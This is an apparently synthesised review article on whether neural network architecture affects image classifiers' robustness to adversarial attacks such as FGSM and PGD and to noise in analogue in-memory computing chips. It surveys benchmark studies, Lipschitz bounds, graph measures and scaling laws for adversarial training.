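# Does neural network architecture affect robustness to hardware noise and adversarial perturbations?

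## Adversarial perturbations, hardware noise and what counts as architecture

A neural network is a long series of simple calculations, mostly multiplications and additions. Training on examples sets its adjustable numbers, called weights. Most research on robustness uses image classifiers, which take in pixel values and return a score for each class. The class with the highest score is the network's answer. Even when a picture is easy to classify, the answer can be wrong because someone has altered the picture slightly to fool the network (an adversarial perturbation) or because the chip running the network computes inexactly (hardware noise).

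A network's architecture is its structure before training: how many layers it has, how wide they are, which operations they perform and how they connect. Designers have to choose an architecture anyway, so if some withstand hardware noise or adversarial perturbations better than others, choosing one of those might provide part of the protection with little extra effort.

### Attacks on the input

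Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, give the usual definition of an adversarial image. If a network classifies an image x correctly, another valid image z is adversarial for x when the network gives z a different label and the distance between z and x is no more than ε, the perturbation budget. Distance usually means the largest change to any single pixel value (the ℓ∞ distance). A common budget for small photographs is 8/255 of the range of a pixel value, or about 3 per cent, and the attacker may change every pixel by up to that much in either direction.

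Finding z means climbing the loss, the measure of error that training pushes down. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, did it in a single step, the fast gradient sign method: compute how the loss responds to each pixel, then move each pixel by ε in whichever direction raises the loss. Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many smaller steps. In the form that Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, made standard, each step is

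x(t+1) = Π[ x(t) + α · sign(∇ₓL(θ, x(t), y)) ]

where θ stands for the weights, y for the correct label, L for the loss and α for the step size. The operation Π pulls any pixel that has strayed beyond the budget back to its edge.

The same paper wrote defence as a problem with an attack inside it:

minimise over θ the average of [ max over ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

The inner maximum is the attacker's task, and the outer minimum is ordinary training on the perturbed images the attacker finds. In practice, the trainer runs PGD against the current network, updates the weights on the perturbed images, and repeats, a procedure called adversarial training. Robust accuracy is the share of inputs that a network classifies correctly under a stated attack and budget. Mądry and colleagues used adversarial training to produce a network whose robust accuracy under their strongest attack was 46 per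 cent on the test images of CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small colour photographs in ten classes.

Measured robust accuracy can only overstate a network's robustness, because an attack may fail through its own weakness. Croce and Hein found two such weaknesses in PGD. Its fixed step size is often poorly suited to the network, and its usual loss, cross-entropy, becomes flat when the network is extremely confident, so the gradient that guides the attack rounds to zero. When they divided the output scores of one published defence by a constant, which leaves every decision unchanged, PGD worked far better. Comparing architectures under PGD alone therefore risks mistaking a difference in output scale for a difference in robustness.

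Their remedy, AutoAttack, is a fixed set of four attacks with no parameters to tune. Two are versions of PGD that set their step sizes automatically, one of which uses a loss unaffected by the scale of the model's outputs. The third, FAB, searches for the smallest perturbation that changes the predicted label. The fourth, Square Attack, uses random search and needs no gradients. They ran AutoAttack on more than 50 classifiers from 35 papers. Robust accuracy was lower than the original paper reported in all but two cases, and more than 10 points lower for 13 models.

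RobustBench, the field's main public leaderboard, now uses AutoAttack to score models. In *VanillaBench*, Bunzel (2026) counted 98 defended CIFAR-10 models on the leaderboard at a perturbation budget of 8/255. Their mean robust accuracy is 53.44 per cent, and the best model reaches 75.28 per cent. That model's accuracy on unaltered images is 93.6 per cent, compared with 99.5 per cent for the best undefended classifiers.

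### Errors in the hardware

All digital chips round numbers, but analogue in-memory computing accepts larger errors to save energy. An ordinary processor spends much of its time and power moving weights from memory to the arithmetic unit. An analogue chip avoids this by leaving the weights in place and using electric current to multiply. It stores each weight as the conductance of a tiny device, which is how easily the device passes current. In phase-change memory, the device is a speck of material that can be amorphous, crystalline or something in between. The overview *The Role of Phase-Change Memory in Edge Computing and Analog In-Memory Computing* explains that this range of states lets one device store many levels of conductance.

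The devices sit at the crossings of a grid of wires, called a crossbar. The chip converts each input number into a voltage, or into a pulse of a certain length, and applies it to one row. Each device performs a multiplication, because the current through it equals voltage times conductance. The currents that meet on a column wire add up, by Kirchhoff's law, so each column produces one weighted sum of the inputs and the whole grid multiplies a vector by a matrix in one step. For a negative weight, the chip uses a second device and subtracts its current. The chip used in *The Inherent Adversarial Robustness of Analog In-Memory Computing* (Lammie, Büchel and colleagues, 2024) has grids of 256 by 256 cells, with four devices in each cell.

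Rasch, Mackin and colleagues (2023), in *Hardware-aware training for large-scale and diverse deep learning inference workloads*, wrote down where the errors enter. Leaving aside voltage losses along the wires, column i returns

yᵢ = Σⱼ ( wᵢⱼ(t) + σ_w ξᵢⱼ ) xⱼ + σ_out ξᵢ

where every ξ is a fresh random draw from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1.

The stored weight wᵢⱼ(t) differs from its intended value from the start because writing a conductance is inexact. This error, called programming noise, remains until the device is rewritten. In measurements on phase-change devices, its standard deviation was about 0.26 microsiemens (a unit of conductance) for weights near zero and about 1.06 microsiemens for the largest weights.

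The stored weight also depends on the time t, because the material relaxes after writing and its conductance falls. Rasch and colleagues use the law

g(t) = g₀ · ((t + 20 s) / 20 s)^(−ν)

with an exponent ν of about 0.05 for large conductances. A device with exactly that exponent keeps 77 per cent of its conductance after an hour, 66 per cent after a day and 49 per cent after a year. If every device drifted alike, the chip could simply scale its outputs back up, and chips do make such a correction. But ν varies from device to device, and the correction cannot remove that part. Estimates of the damage differ widely. Gambella, Pittorino and Roveri (2026), in *HERCULES*, a survey of automated architecture design, cite a case in which drift took a CIFAR-10 network from 93.75 per cent accuracy to guessing within 1,000 seconds. Rasch and colleagues simulated a 32-layer network with the correction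 switched on, and its error rose only from 12.25 per cent one second after programming to 18.49 per cent a year later.

The term σ_w ξᵢⱼ is read noise. Conductances flicker, so the same multiplication gives a slightly different result a moment later. The last term is output noise, from amplifiers and other circuits at the end of the column. Lammie and colleagues stress that an error in a weight is multiplied by the input, so it vanishes when the input is zero, whereas output noise has the same size regardless of the input.

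Then there is conversion between digital and analogue, typically at 8 bits. This is a case of quantisation, the rounding of numbers to a small set of values. With q bits and a range from −b to b, the rule in Rasch and colleagues is

Q(z) = s · round(z / s), with s = 2b / (2^q − 2)

and anything outside the range moves to its edge. Eight bits allow 255 levels and four bits only 15. Designers also quantise weights and activations (the numbers that pass between layers) on purpose, in purely digital chips, to save memory and energy. Quantisation is predictable in a way that analogue noise is not, since the same input always produces the same rounding error.

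Before any drift, the combined errors in Rasch and colleagues' simulated crossbar make its output vector differ from the correct one by about 15 per cent of its length. Rounding to 4 bits would cause about as much error in a single multiplication.

Hardware-aware training teaches a network to tolerate a chip's errors by simulating them during training. It draws new weight noise for each small batch of examples, so that the final weights work across many draws. The simulation usually omits drift because, as *Optimised weight programming for analogue memory-based deep neural networks* notes, a time-dependent effect is hard to include in the training loss. The 32-layer network of Rasch and colleagues misclassified 5.80 per cent of images when run digitally. After an hour on the simulated chip, it misclassified 13.14 per cent when copied over directly and 6.99 per cent with hardware-aware training.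 Quantisation-aware training does the same with rounding errors. Adversarial training has a similar objective, but it minimises the maximum loss over input changes rather than the average loss over random errors.

### One score, three disturbances

A short calculation shows how much that swap matters. A CIFAR-10 image has 32 × 32 pixels with three colour values each, which makes 3,072 inputs. Suppose a classifier computes a single score, w·x = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + …, where every weight is +1 or −1, and uses the sign of the score to decide between two classes.

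An attacker with budget ε adds ε to every input whose weight is +1 and subtracts ε from every input whose weight is −1. All 3,072 changes push the score in the same direction, so it moves by 3,072ε, or about 96 when ε = 8/255. If the changes are the same size but each has a random sign, most of them cancel. The standard deviation of the total is then √3,072 · ε, or about 55ε, which comes to 1.7, 55 times smaller than the shift the attacker causes.

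Goodfellow and colleagues made this argument in general form and supported it with an experiment on handwritten digits. A network without any defence misclassified 89.4 per cent of their adversarial images. Training on images with random changes of ±ε barely helped, and the network still misclassified 86.2 per cent. Adversarial training, with a larger network, reduced the figure to 17.9 per cent.

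Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard (2016), in *Robustness of classifiers*, proved that noise in a random direction must be about √d times as long as the shortest adversarial perturbation to change the label, where d is the number of inputs and length is Euclidean. The result holds for linear classifiers and for any classifier whose decision boundary curves little, and their measurements on deep image networks agreed with it. *Analysis of classifiers' robustness to adversarial perturbations* (2015) had already described a linear classifier with 2,500 inputs that withstood random noise at least 15 times as large as adversarial noise. By the formula of Fawzi and colleagues for linear classifiers, an attacker who can change only a randomly chosen 1 per cent of the input dimensions needs a perturbation only ten times as long as the shortest adversarial perturbation.

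Hardware noise changes the weights, not the image. If each weight has an independent error with standard deviation σ, the score changes by about σ times the length of x, regardless of ε or the size of the weights. A uniform grey image with every value at 0.5 has a length of about 28, so an error of 0.04 per weight changes the score by about 1.1. The score for a black image doesn't change.

A second classifier shows why no single test can cover all this. It has one weight of 55.4 and 3,071 weights of zero. Its weight vector has the same length as the first classifier's, but it would classify photographs very poorly.

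| Disturbance | 3,072 weights of size 1 | One weight of 55.4, the rest zero |
|---|---|---|
| Worst-case input change of size ε | 3,072ε | 55.4ε |
| Random input change of size ε | about 55.4ε | 55.4ε |
| Noise of standard deviation σ on every weight | σ × length of x | σ × length of x |

The two classifiers would be equally robust in a test with random input noise, but the first would be 55 times as fragile under attack. On an actual crossbar, weight noise would make the second more fragile. Engineers scale each column so that its largest weight uses the full range of conductance, so a single huge weight makes the device errors on all the small ones count for more. With the programming noise that Rasch and colleagues measured, the second classifier's score would vary several times as much as the first's.

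Deep networks are not linear, so this calculation should not be taken as an explanation of how they fail. Goodfellow and colleagues thought it was one, arguing that networks are vulnerable because they behave too linearly. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) tested this by computing the exact linear pieces that make up a network near an image. The image and its adversarial version lay on different pieces, and the network's output changed slope significantly more often along the attack direction than along a random one. The distinction between aligned and random changes still holds after this finding, but the factor of 55 may not.

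### What counts as architecture

A network's architecture includes its width, depth, operations and the connections between them. It does not include the weights, the training data, the training method or the number of bits the chip uses to store each value, although some automated methods choose the number of bits along with the architecture. Making a network wider or deeper changes both its architecture and its size, so a claim that size explains robustness is partly a claim about architecture. Most disputes are about which operations to use and how to connect them at a given size.

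To study wiring, researchers like a set of networks small enough to test completely. NAS-Bench-201 is the one that recurs most often. Every network in it has the same outer skeleton and repeats one small building block, the cell. A cell has four nodes, each holding an intermediate version of the image, and six edges, one for every pair of nodes. Each edge carries one of five operations:

- a 3×3 convolution, which computes each output position from a 3×3 neighbourhood with learned weights
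- a 1×1 convolution, which does so from a single position
- 3×3 average pooling, which averages a neighbourhood and learns nothing
- a skip connection, which copies its input
- "zero", which deletes the edge

Five choices for each of six edges give 5⁶ = 15,625 possible cells. Skips and deletions make many of these equivalent, leaving 6,466 distinct networks.

Two studies have now tested every network in this set, one for each disturbance. Jung, Lukasik and Keuper (2023), in *Neural Architecture Design and Robustness*, attacked all 6,466 networks at a range of perturbation budgets, after ordinary training with no defence. Bessalah, Abdelmoumen and colleagues (2025), in *AnalogNAS-Bench*, ran the networks on simulated phase-change hardware with 8-bit converters, output noise and drift correction, before and after hardware-aware training. They averaged each accuracy over 25 runs because a single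 noisy run is weak evidence. The shared skeleton makes these comparisons well controlled, but it also means they provide no evidence about much deeper or wider networks. Small convolutional networks run on small photographs are also a narrow sample of the networks people use.

Two measuring tools come up in nearly every such study. The first is flatness, which means that the loss changes little under a small disturbance; its opposite is sharpness. The word is treacherous unless one adds what gets disturbed. Sharpness in the weights is

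max over ‖v‖ ≤ ρ of L(θ + v, x, y) − L(θ, x, y)

for some small radius ρ, and sharpness in the inputs is

max over ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε of L(θ, x + δ, y) − L(θ, x, y).

The first formula resembles hardware noise, except that it uses the worst weight error, whereas a chip's errors are random. The second includes the problem an attacker solves. Flatness in one sense does not obviously imply flatness in the other. Some search methods that Gambella and colleagues review use a third sense of flatness. They alter the architecture slightly and favour designs whose neighbours also perform well.

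The other tool is rank correlation, which compares two orderings of the same networks, for instance by accuracy on a digital chip and by accuracy on an analogue one. It runs from −1 (exactly reversed) through 0 (unrelated) to 1 (identical). Kendall's coefficient, τ, is the share of network pairs that the two orderings rank the same way minus the share they rank in opposite ways. Spearman's coefficient is the ordinary correlation between the rank numbers, and its values are not interchangeable with Kendall's. Bessalah and colleagues report a Kendall τ of 0.95 between ordinary accuracy and accuracy after quantisation-aware training, so the orderings agree on about 97 pairs in 100. Between ordinary accuracy and accuracy under untreated analogue noise, τ is 0.33, which means agreement on about two pairs in three, compared with one in two for unrelated orderings. Hardware-aware training raises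 this τ to 0.66.

### Three views

Researchers disagree about how architecture affects robustness. Some think structure matters a great deal, and Jung and colleagues' results support them: networks with equal numbers of parameters ranged from 20 to 41 per cent in mean accuracy under attack. Others give most of the credit to training, data and size. Mądry and colleagues found that a network needs much more capacity to resist strong attacks than to classify clean images. The leaderboard cannot settle this disagreement because, as *FastAT Benchmark* (2026) points out, its entries differ in architecture, training budget and use of synthetic images all at once. A third group holds that automated architecture search, which proposes, scores and selects designs, can find robust networks if robustness is part of the score. Experiments can address the questions that divide these views. They can test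 whether the differences between structures survive adversarial training, which structures withstand analogue noise, and whether the same ones tolerate coarse quantisation. They can also test whether flatness protects against disturbances to both weights and inputs, and whether a network that resists one kind of disturbance tends to resist the other. For architecture search, the open question is whether it finds anything that random choice or a bigger network would not.

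## The view that structure decides robustness

A network is a chain of layers, so a change to the image or an error inside the chip must pass through every later layer before it can change the output. Each layer amplifies or reduces that change or error. If the architecture limits the amplification, the argument goes, a designer can settle much of the network's robustness before training begins.

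### How a disturbance grows

A layer's gain is the largest factor by which it can stretch the distance between two inputs. Mathematicians call this the Lipschitz constant. For a layer that multiplies its input by a matrix of weights, the gain is the matrix's largest singular value, which is the most it can lengthen any vector. The usual operation between such layers, ReLU, replaces negative numbers with zero and has a gain of 1. When layers follow one another, their gains multiply:

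gain of the network ≤ gain of layer 1 × gain of layer 2 × … × gain of layer K

*Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013), which introduced the term "adversarial examples", applied this reasoning to a large image classifier and found that instability could arise as early as the first convolutional layer.

Small differences in gain compound quickly across layers. A disturbance cannot grow at any depth if each layer has a gain of 1.0, but with a gain of 1.2 it can grow by a factor of 1.2¹⁰, or about 6.2, over ten layers and about 9,100 over fifty.

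Wiring matters because the gains of parallel branches add up when the network sums their outputs. A skip connection has a gain of 1, so a block that adds one to a branch with gain 0.2 can have a gain of up to 1.2, and ten such blocks can have a gain of up to about 6.2. If each block instead took 0.8 of its input plus 0.2 of a branch with gain 1, the bound would be 1 for any number of blocks. The choice of operations matters too. Max-pooling, which keeps only the largest value in each neighbourhood, never amplifies. Self-attention, the central operation in transformers, has no finite gain over all possible inputs, so *Training Transformers with Enforced Lipschitz Bounds* (Newhouse, Hess and colleagues, 2025) uses a modified version to obtain a bound.

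The same arithmetic applies to hardware noise, and this breadth is much of the argument's appeal. An error in one layer's weights produces an error in that layer's output, which later layers stretch. Suppose each of ten layers adds an error of length e to its output. With a gain of 1.2 per layer, the total error at the end can reach 26e, compared with 10e when every gain is 1.

A known gain also gives a guarantee. Brau, Piras and colleagues (2026), in *Lipschitz Thinking*, a tutorial on networks with bounded gain, state the theorem. If the network's gain is at most L and the winning score beats the runner-up by m, no perturbation of Euclidean length below

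m / (L√2)

can change the answer. With a lead of m = 1, the safe distance is 0.71 when L = 1 and only 0.11 when L = 6.2. A CIFAR-10 image in which every value has moved by 8/255 lies about 1.74 from the original, so covering the usual perturbation budget in full would take a lead of about 2.5 in the first case and 15 in the second.

Some networks apply this principle by keeping every layer's gain at 1 or below. The most ambitious is *LipNeXt* (2026), which uses orthogonal matrices because they preserve a vector's length, and replaces one kind of convolution with a shift of the image. The design scales to billions of parameters and set new records for certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 and three harder image collections, including the 1,000-class ImageNet. Certified accuracy is the share of images that a network classifies correctly with a proof that no perturbation within the budget changes the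 answer. These results are the best evidence that design can make a network robust. However, the guarantee depends on constraining the weights throughout training, which goes beyond the usual meaning of "architecture".

### Loose bounds and trained weights

For ordinary networks, the product of the layers' gains is usually far too pessimistic a bound. Suppose one layer doubles the first of two numbers and halves the second, and the next layer does the reverse. Each has a gain of 2, so the bound is 4, yet together they return every input unchanged. The bound is exact only when the direction one layer stretches most is also the direction the next layer stretches most. *Lipschitz regularity of deep neural networks* (2018) showed that every activation layer may loosen the bound by a further factor.

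These losses become enormous as networks get deeper. For AlexNet, an early image classifier, *On Lipschitz Bounds of General Convolutional Neural Networks* (2018) computed a bound of 2,510, while the largest stretch in its samples was 0.0073. Khromov and Singh (2023), in *Some Fundamental Aspects about Lipschitz Continuity of Neural Networks*, compared the product of gains for ResNet50, a 50-layer network, with the largest stretch they could measure around ImageNet pictures, and found a gap of about 40 orders of magnitude. In a toy problem with two inputs, where they could sample the whole space densely, the true value was about 144. The measured lower bound was close, at 136, and the product was 389, less than three times too large.

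A bound on a network's sensitivity can be useless even when the network behaves well. Newhouse and colleagues trained a transformer for which multiplying the layers' gains gave a bound of 10²⁶⁴. Yet its largest internal value on a test batch was 160, compared with 148,480 in an unconstrained network of equal accuracy.

Training also changes the gains. Khromov and Singh found that the measured stretch of a fully connected network grew 63-fold during training with 256 units per hidden layer, and 40-fold with 65,536. Newhouse and colleagues compared two simple networks that both classified about 45 per cent of CIFAR-10 images correctly. They trained the first with a standard optimiser, and the second with a different optimiser and a cap on the weights. The first network had a bound of 7,618.8 and the second had a bound of 15.2. The second kept more of its accuracy as attacks grew stronger.

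A small gain does not by itself make a network robust, either. Dividing all of a network's scores by ten divides both its gain and the winning class's lead by ten, so the safe distance doesn't change. Robustness requires a large lead relative to the gain, and a network learns its leads from data.

Training therefore sets the gains within limits imposed by the structure. The theory does not show how much each contributes in practice. Measuring this requires fixing the training and varying only the structure.

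### One training recipe, 6,466 networks

Jung and colleagues came close to doing that with the networks of NAS-Bench-201. Every network was trained for the same 200 epochs, with random flips and crops of the images. The benchmark includes a version of each network trained on each of three image datasets, so they tested 19,398 trained networks.

They used four attacks: the single-step fast gradient sign method (FGSM), PGD with 40 steps, AutoAttack's adaptive version of PGD with 100 steps, and Square Attack with 5,000 random queries. They set perturbation budgets from 0.1/255 to 8/255, and also ran FGSM at 255/255, which lets the attacker change any pixel to any value. For CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 (a similar collection with 100 classes), they also tested 15 ordinary corruptions, such as blur, fog, sensor noise and JPEG compression, each at five severity levels.

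Their best-known result is that mean accuracy under attack ranged from 20 to 41 per cent across 408 networks tested on CIFAR-10. Each network's cell has exactly two 3×3 convolutions and no 1×1 convolutions, so the networks all have the same number of parameters and differ only in where the convolutions sit and what fills the other four edges.

The most robust of the 408 architectures usually placed one convolution after another, and none had a convolution running directly from the cell's input to its output. A skip connection on that direct path did not reduce robustness as long as stacked convolutions ran alongside it. The layer-gain argument is consistent with this result but does not predict it. Two convolutions that each have gain g have a combined bound of g² in series and 2g in parallel, so stacking gives the lower bound only when g is below 2.

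The 20-to-41 range comes from a mean over all four attacks and every budget, which can hide failure at larger budgets. PGD, adaptive PGD and Square Attack each used seven budgets, three of which were 1/255 or smaller. A hypothetical network that scored 90, 70, 45, 10, 3, 1 and 0 per cent as the budget grew would average 31 per cent despite failing completely at 8/255. The comparison also does not control for accuracy on unaltered images, and a network that classifies fewer of those correctly has less accuracy to lose.

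The comparison is fairer among networks that all do well on unaltered images. Jung and colleagues ran local search, which starts from one network and repeatedly moves to a better neighbour, 100 times for each of two goals. The table shows average accuracy on CIFAR-10 in per cent, with a budget of 1/255 for every attack.

| Networks | Unaltered | FGSM | PGD | Adaptive PGD | Square |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
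| Chosen for accuracy on unaltered images | 94.65 | 63.95 | 41.17 | 18.74 | 69.59 |
| Chosen for accuracy under FGSM | 93.86 | 69.10 | 48.27 | 23.18 | 69.47 |
| Best in the whole set, column by column | 94.68 | 69.24 | 58.85 | 54.02 | 73.61 |

Structure had a real effect here, raising accuracy by seven points under PGD and more than four under adaptive PGD while lowering ordinary accuracy by less than one point. But these networks are still weak. In the first row, adaptive PGD cut accuracy from about 95 to 19 per cent with an eighth of the usual budget. An equally good attack at 8/255 would leave accuracy no higher than 19 per cent, because a larger budget only gives the attacker more choices.

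In the network with the best accuracy on unaltered images, replacing a particular 3×3 convolution with average pooling improved accuracy under attack, even though it removed weights. Across the whole set of networks, however, larger ones were generally more robust, so the same data also give some support to the view that robustness comes from size.

The results across disturbances and datasets are harder to explain on this view. Rankings of the networks under different corruptions were mostly uncorrelated, so a structure that handles fog well may handle blur badly. Rankings by FGSM accuracy carried over from one dataset to another, but for the three stronger attacks the correlation between datasets was close to zero or negative. If structure alone decided robustness, the same structures should have done well on all three datasets.

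### Predicting robustness from slopes and curvature

Since the product of gains is so loose, it makes sense to measure sensitivity around real images instead. The Jacobian J(x) is the table of derivatives of every output score with respect to every input value at image x, so a small perturbation δ changes the scores by about J(x)δ. Jung and colleagues summarised it by its Frobenius norm, the square root of the sum of its squared entries. They also took the largest eigenvalue of the Hessian, the table of second derivatives of the loss with respect to the inputs. This eigenvalue measures the sharpest curvature of the loss around an image, so it is a form of sharpness in the inputs. They averaged both measures over ten batches of 256 images, for networks before and after training.

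Both measures ranked the networks well under FGSM, and under the other attacks when the budget was small. At large budgets they ranked them poorly, especially under adaptive PGD. One would expect this because both measures describe the network at a single point, so they are accurate close to the image, but an attacker with a budget of 8/255 can move far from it.

Combining many such measures gives better predictions. In *An Evaluation of Zero-Cost Proxies*, Lukasik, Moeller and Keuper (2023) used 15 measures that need no training, including the Jacobian and Hessian measures and the parameter count. They fitted a random forest, a standard prediction method, to 80 per cent of the networks and tested it on the rest. On CIFAR-10 it explained 97 per cent of the variance in ordinary accuracy. At a budget of 1/255 it explained 88 per cent of the variance in accuracy under FGSM, but only about 65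 per cent under PGD and adaptive PGD. The best single measure explained 84 per cent of the variance in ordinary accuracy, but nothing useful of the variance under either kind of PGD.

This is encouraging for the structural view, because about two-thirds of the differences under a serious attack were predictable before training. However, some of that predictive power may come from network size, and the budget was small.

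### Searched and hand-designed networks

The networks in NAS-Bench-201 are small and similar to one another. Devaguptapu, Agarwal and colleagues (*On Adversarial Robustness*, 2021) compared networks that people use in practice, again without adversarial training, at a perturbation budget of 8/255. On CIFAR-10, they tested five hand-designed networks and five found by automated search.

The searched networks were more accurate than the hand-designed ones on unaltered images, at about 97 to 98 per cent compared with 93 to 95. Most of them were also more accurate under FGSM, where the searched networks scored 52 to 66 per cent and the hand-designed ones 50 to 54. Under ten steps of PGD, the hand-designed networks did better, scoring 20 to 26 per cent while the searched ones scored only 3 to 11. NSGA-Net, a searched design, fell from 66 per cent under FGSM to 11 under PGD, so its high FGSM score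 was mostly due to the weakness of a one-step attack.

The networks' training also differed, so this result does not establish that search produces fragile structures. Devaguptapu and colleagues used published weights where they could and otherwise trained each network until it matched its published accuracy. A better-controlled comparison in the same study used DARTS, a popular search method that chooses from a large set of possible cells. Networks built from cells drawn at random from that set, and trained by the usual DARTS procedure, averaged 14.5 per cent under PGD, against 7 to 10 per cent for three searched designs. The random networks were also smaller. Their scores varied widely, with a standard deviation of 4.7 points over four runs. Combining several small random networks, with the same total number of cells, raised the average to 21.7 per cent and nearly removed the variation.

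The lead of hand-designed networks on ImageNet depended mostly on one family, the DenseNets, so it was less general than the paper's summary suggests. DenseNet-169 kept 10.5 per cent top-five accuracy under PGD. ProxylessNAS, a searched network, kept 6.5 per cent, more than the hand-designed ResNet-50 and VGG-16. EfficientNet-B4, an enlarged version of a design that began with search, had the highest score, 17.0 per cent. Larger EfficientNets did worse, and the 66-million-parameter version scored 11.2 per cent. However, the comparison used the same image size for all of them, while the EfficientNet recipe enlarges the images along with the network.

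The absolute figures also look too high. An undefended ResNet-18 kept 23 per cent accuracy on CIFAR-10 under adaptive PGD at 8/255, more than Jung and colleagues' most accurate networks kept at 1/255. The attack on the ResNet-18 used only 10 steps, while Jung and colleagues used 100. More steps would probably have lowered all these scores and might have changed their order.

### Networks as graphs

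If wiring matters, some general property of the wiring diagram might predict robustness. In *Exploring robust architectures for deep artificial neural networks*, Waqas, Farooq and colleagues (2022) borrowed candidate properties from the study of brain, financial and social networks. They generated 2.3 million random graphs, selected 54 that covered the range, and turned each into several kinds of image classifier. Nodes became channels, and edges determined which channels passed values to which.

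One of their two main measures was topological entropy, H = log λ, where λ is the largest eigenvalue of the matrix recording which nodes connect. If every node has k neighbours, λ is k, so entropy largely reflects how densely the graph is connected. The other measure, Ollivier-Ricci curvature, compares the neighbourhoods of two nodes and is high when those neighbourhoods are close together.

Across 54 versions of ResNet-18 trained on ImageNet, entropy had a Pearson correlation of 0.69 with accuracy under PGD and 0.85 with accuracy under the Carlini–Wagner attack, which looks for a perturbation of small Euclidean length. But entropy also had a correlation of 0.73 with accuracy on unaltered images, so the better-connected networks may simply have been better classifiers. The correlation with PGD accuracy was weaker on CIFAR-100, at 0.39, and was not statistically significant on CIFAR-10.

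The effects were also small. Accuracy under PGD on ImageNet averaged 22.75 per cent, with a spread of 1.39 points across the 54 networks. The perturbation budget was 0.001, about a quarter of 1/255. The attack was crude because its step size was nearly eight times the budget, so every step overshot and was pulled back to the edge of the allowed range.

A network's basic operation, fully connected or convolutional, mattered far more than the wiring of its graph, but how much the choice helped depended on the attack. On CIFAR-10, with a PGD budget of about 2/255, average accuracy fell from 66.3 to 33.6 per cent for fully connected networks and from 84.2 to 8.1 per cent for convolutional ones. Under the Carlini–Wagner attack, the two types ended with similar accuracy, at 32.3 and 34.4 per cent respectively.

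Later work has looked beyond wiring alone. *Analyzing Neural Network Robustness Using Graph Curvature* (Tan, Sia and colleagues, 2024) uses curvature to find bottlenecks, which are connections that carry much of the signal to the outputs. On handwritten digits, bottlenecks were more common for inputs on which a network was less robust. Because the number of bottlenecks in a single network varies with the input, they must depend on more than its wiring.

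### Networks with no defence

The main objection to all three comparisons is that none of the networks had adversarial training. A strong attack at 8/255 defeats nearly every undefended network, so a ranking at that perturbation size mostly compares networks that fail. A structure that fails slightly less often may have no advantage once every network is adversarially trained. In *Robust NAS under adversarial training*, Wu, Liu and colleagues (2024) retrained the same 6,466 networks with adversarial training, and the new ranking under PGD at 8/255 agreed only weakly with Jung and colleagues' ranking (a Spearman correlation of 0.38).

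That means attacking undefended networks at the usual budget can't reliably identify the best structure for a defended one. A narrower claim still holds for the many networks used without adversarial training, which is slow and usually lowers accuracy on ordinary images. In those networks, structure made a difference of several points against very small perturbations, with almost no drawback. The objection is also weaker for hardware noise, because its errors are random, so the analogue tests of these same networks provide separate evidence on this view.

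## The view that training, data and size matter more than wiring

Researchers who play down wiring can cite a large difference in robustness between two networks with the same architecture but different training. *The geometry of neural network decision boundaries* (Paiton, Schultheiss and colleagues, 2026) compared two copies of ResNet-50, one with ordinary training on CIFAR-10 and one with adversarial training. The ordinarily trained copy was slightly more accurate on unaltered images, at 95 per cent against 91. Under perturbations of Euclidean length 0.5, its accuracy fell to zero, while the adversarially trained copy was 65 per cent accurate. By comparison, Jung and colleagues found a gap of 21 points between undefended networks of equal size, averaged over many attacks and budgets.

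People who hold this view can accept that wiring has some effect on robustness. They argue that someone with limited time should work on the training recipe, the data and the size of the network before changing its connections. They make the same argument about networks running on noisy chips.

### Moving the decision boundary

A network's decision boundary is the surface in the space of all possible images where its answer changes from one class to another. For each of 100 test images, Paiton and colleagues searched for the nearest point on this surface, then for the nearest point in a direction at right angles to the first, and so on for 50 directions. On half of the images, they also measured how sharply the boundary bends. Adversarial training moved the boundary farther from the images and made it flatter.

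They then examined WideResNet-70-16, a much larger network from the same residual family. With ordinary training, its boundary was at nearly the same distance from the images as ResNet-50's. With adversarial training, its boundary was farther away than ResNet-50's, but this gap was much smaller than the one between ordinary and adversarial training.

Paiton and colleagues attribute the remaining gap more to training settings than to architecture, since the architectures had hardly differed under ordinary training. That conclusion is hasty, because the two adversarially trained networks differed in structure, size and training settings, and structure might matter only after a network has learned to resist attacks. The sample is also small, with one trained copy of each network per training method and only ten images for the WideResNet's curvature. The main finding still looks reliable because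 it compares identical architectures and the difference is very large.

### Data, size and compute

The leading models on RobustBench commonly use adversarial training, so something else must explain the differences in their scores. In 2023 the best CIFAR-10 entry was a WideResNet with 70.69 per cent robust accuracy under AutoAttack. It was trained using synthetic images, generated to resemble real ones. Peng and colleagues redesigned the WideResNet and raised the record to 71.07 per cent. Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, trained the ordinary WideResNet on 300 million synthetic images and reached about 74 per cent. The extra scale gained about three points, compared with 0.4 from the redesign, but it required more computation.

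The same study produced the first scaling laws for adversarial training, which are formulas that predict a network's loss from the resources that go into it. Bartoldson and colleagues trained eight WideResNets, with 6 million to 316 million parameters, on sets of 5 million to 100 million synthetic images. The images came in seven levels of quality. They measured quality by FID, a statistical distance between generated and real images that would be zero for a perfect generator. Written compactly, their fitted relation is

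L = A / N^α + B(1 + F)^ζ / D^β + E(1 + F)^η

where L is the test loss (a mixture of performance on unaltered and attacked images), N the number of parameters, D the number of training images and F the FID score. The fit supplies the other letters, which are constants.

A larger network reduces only the first term, and more images reduce only the second. Better images reduce both the second term and the third, which is the loss that would remain with an infinitely large network and infinite data. Enlarging the network without improving the data therefore lowers the loss by less and less.

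The best balance between network size and data also depends on the quality of the generated images. With one of the better generators, the best use of ten times more compute was to make the network 3.6 times as large and use 2.7 times as many images. With the worst generator, it was to make the network 5.4 times as large and use only 1.9 times as many images, because adding poor images improves the network less. Earlier record-holding networks balanced size and data poorly. With the same compute, Bartoldson and colleagues gained a point of robust accuracy using a network a third of the size, so their results don't show that a larger network is always more robust.

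Their law also predicts that robust accuracy will level off near 90 per cent. Even with unlimited data, reaching that level would take about 10³⁰ arithmetic operations, roughly a billion times as many as their best network needed. Part of the remaining 10 per cent is due to a flaw in the test, because AutoAttack sometimes changes a picture so much that its original label no longer fits. In a small trial, people also scored only about 90 per cent on the attacked images.

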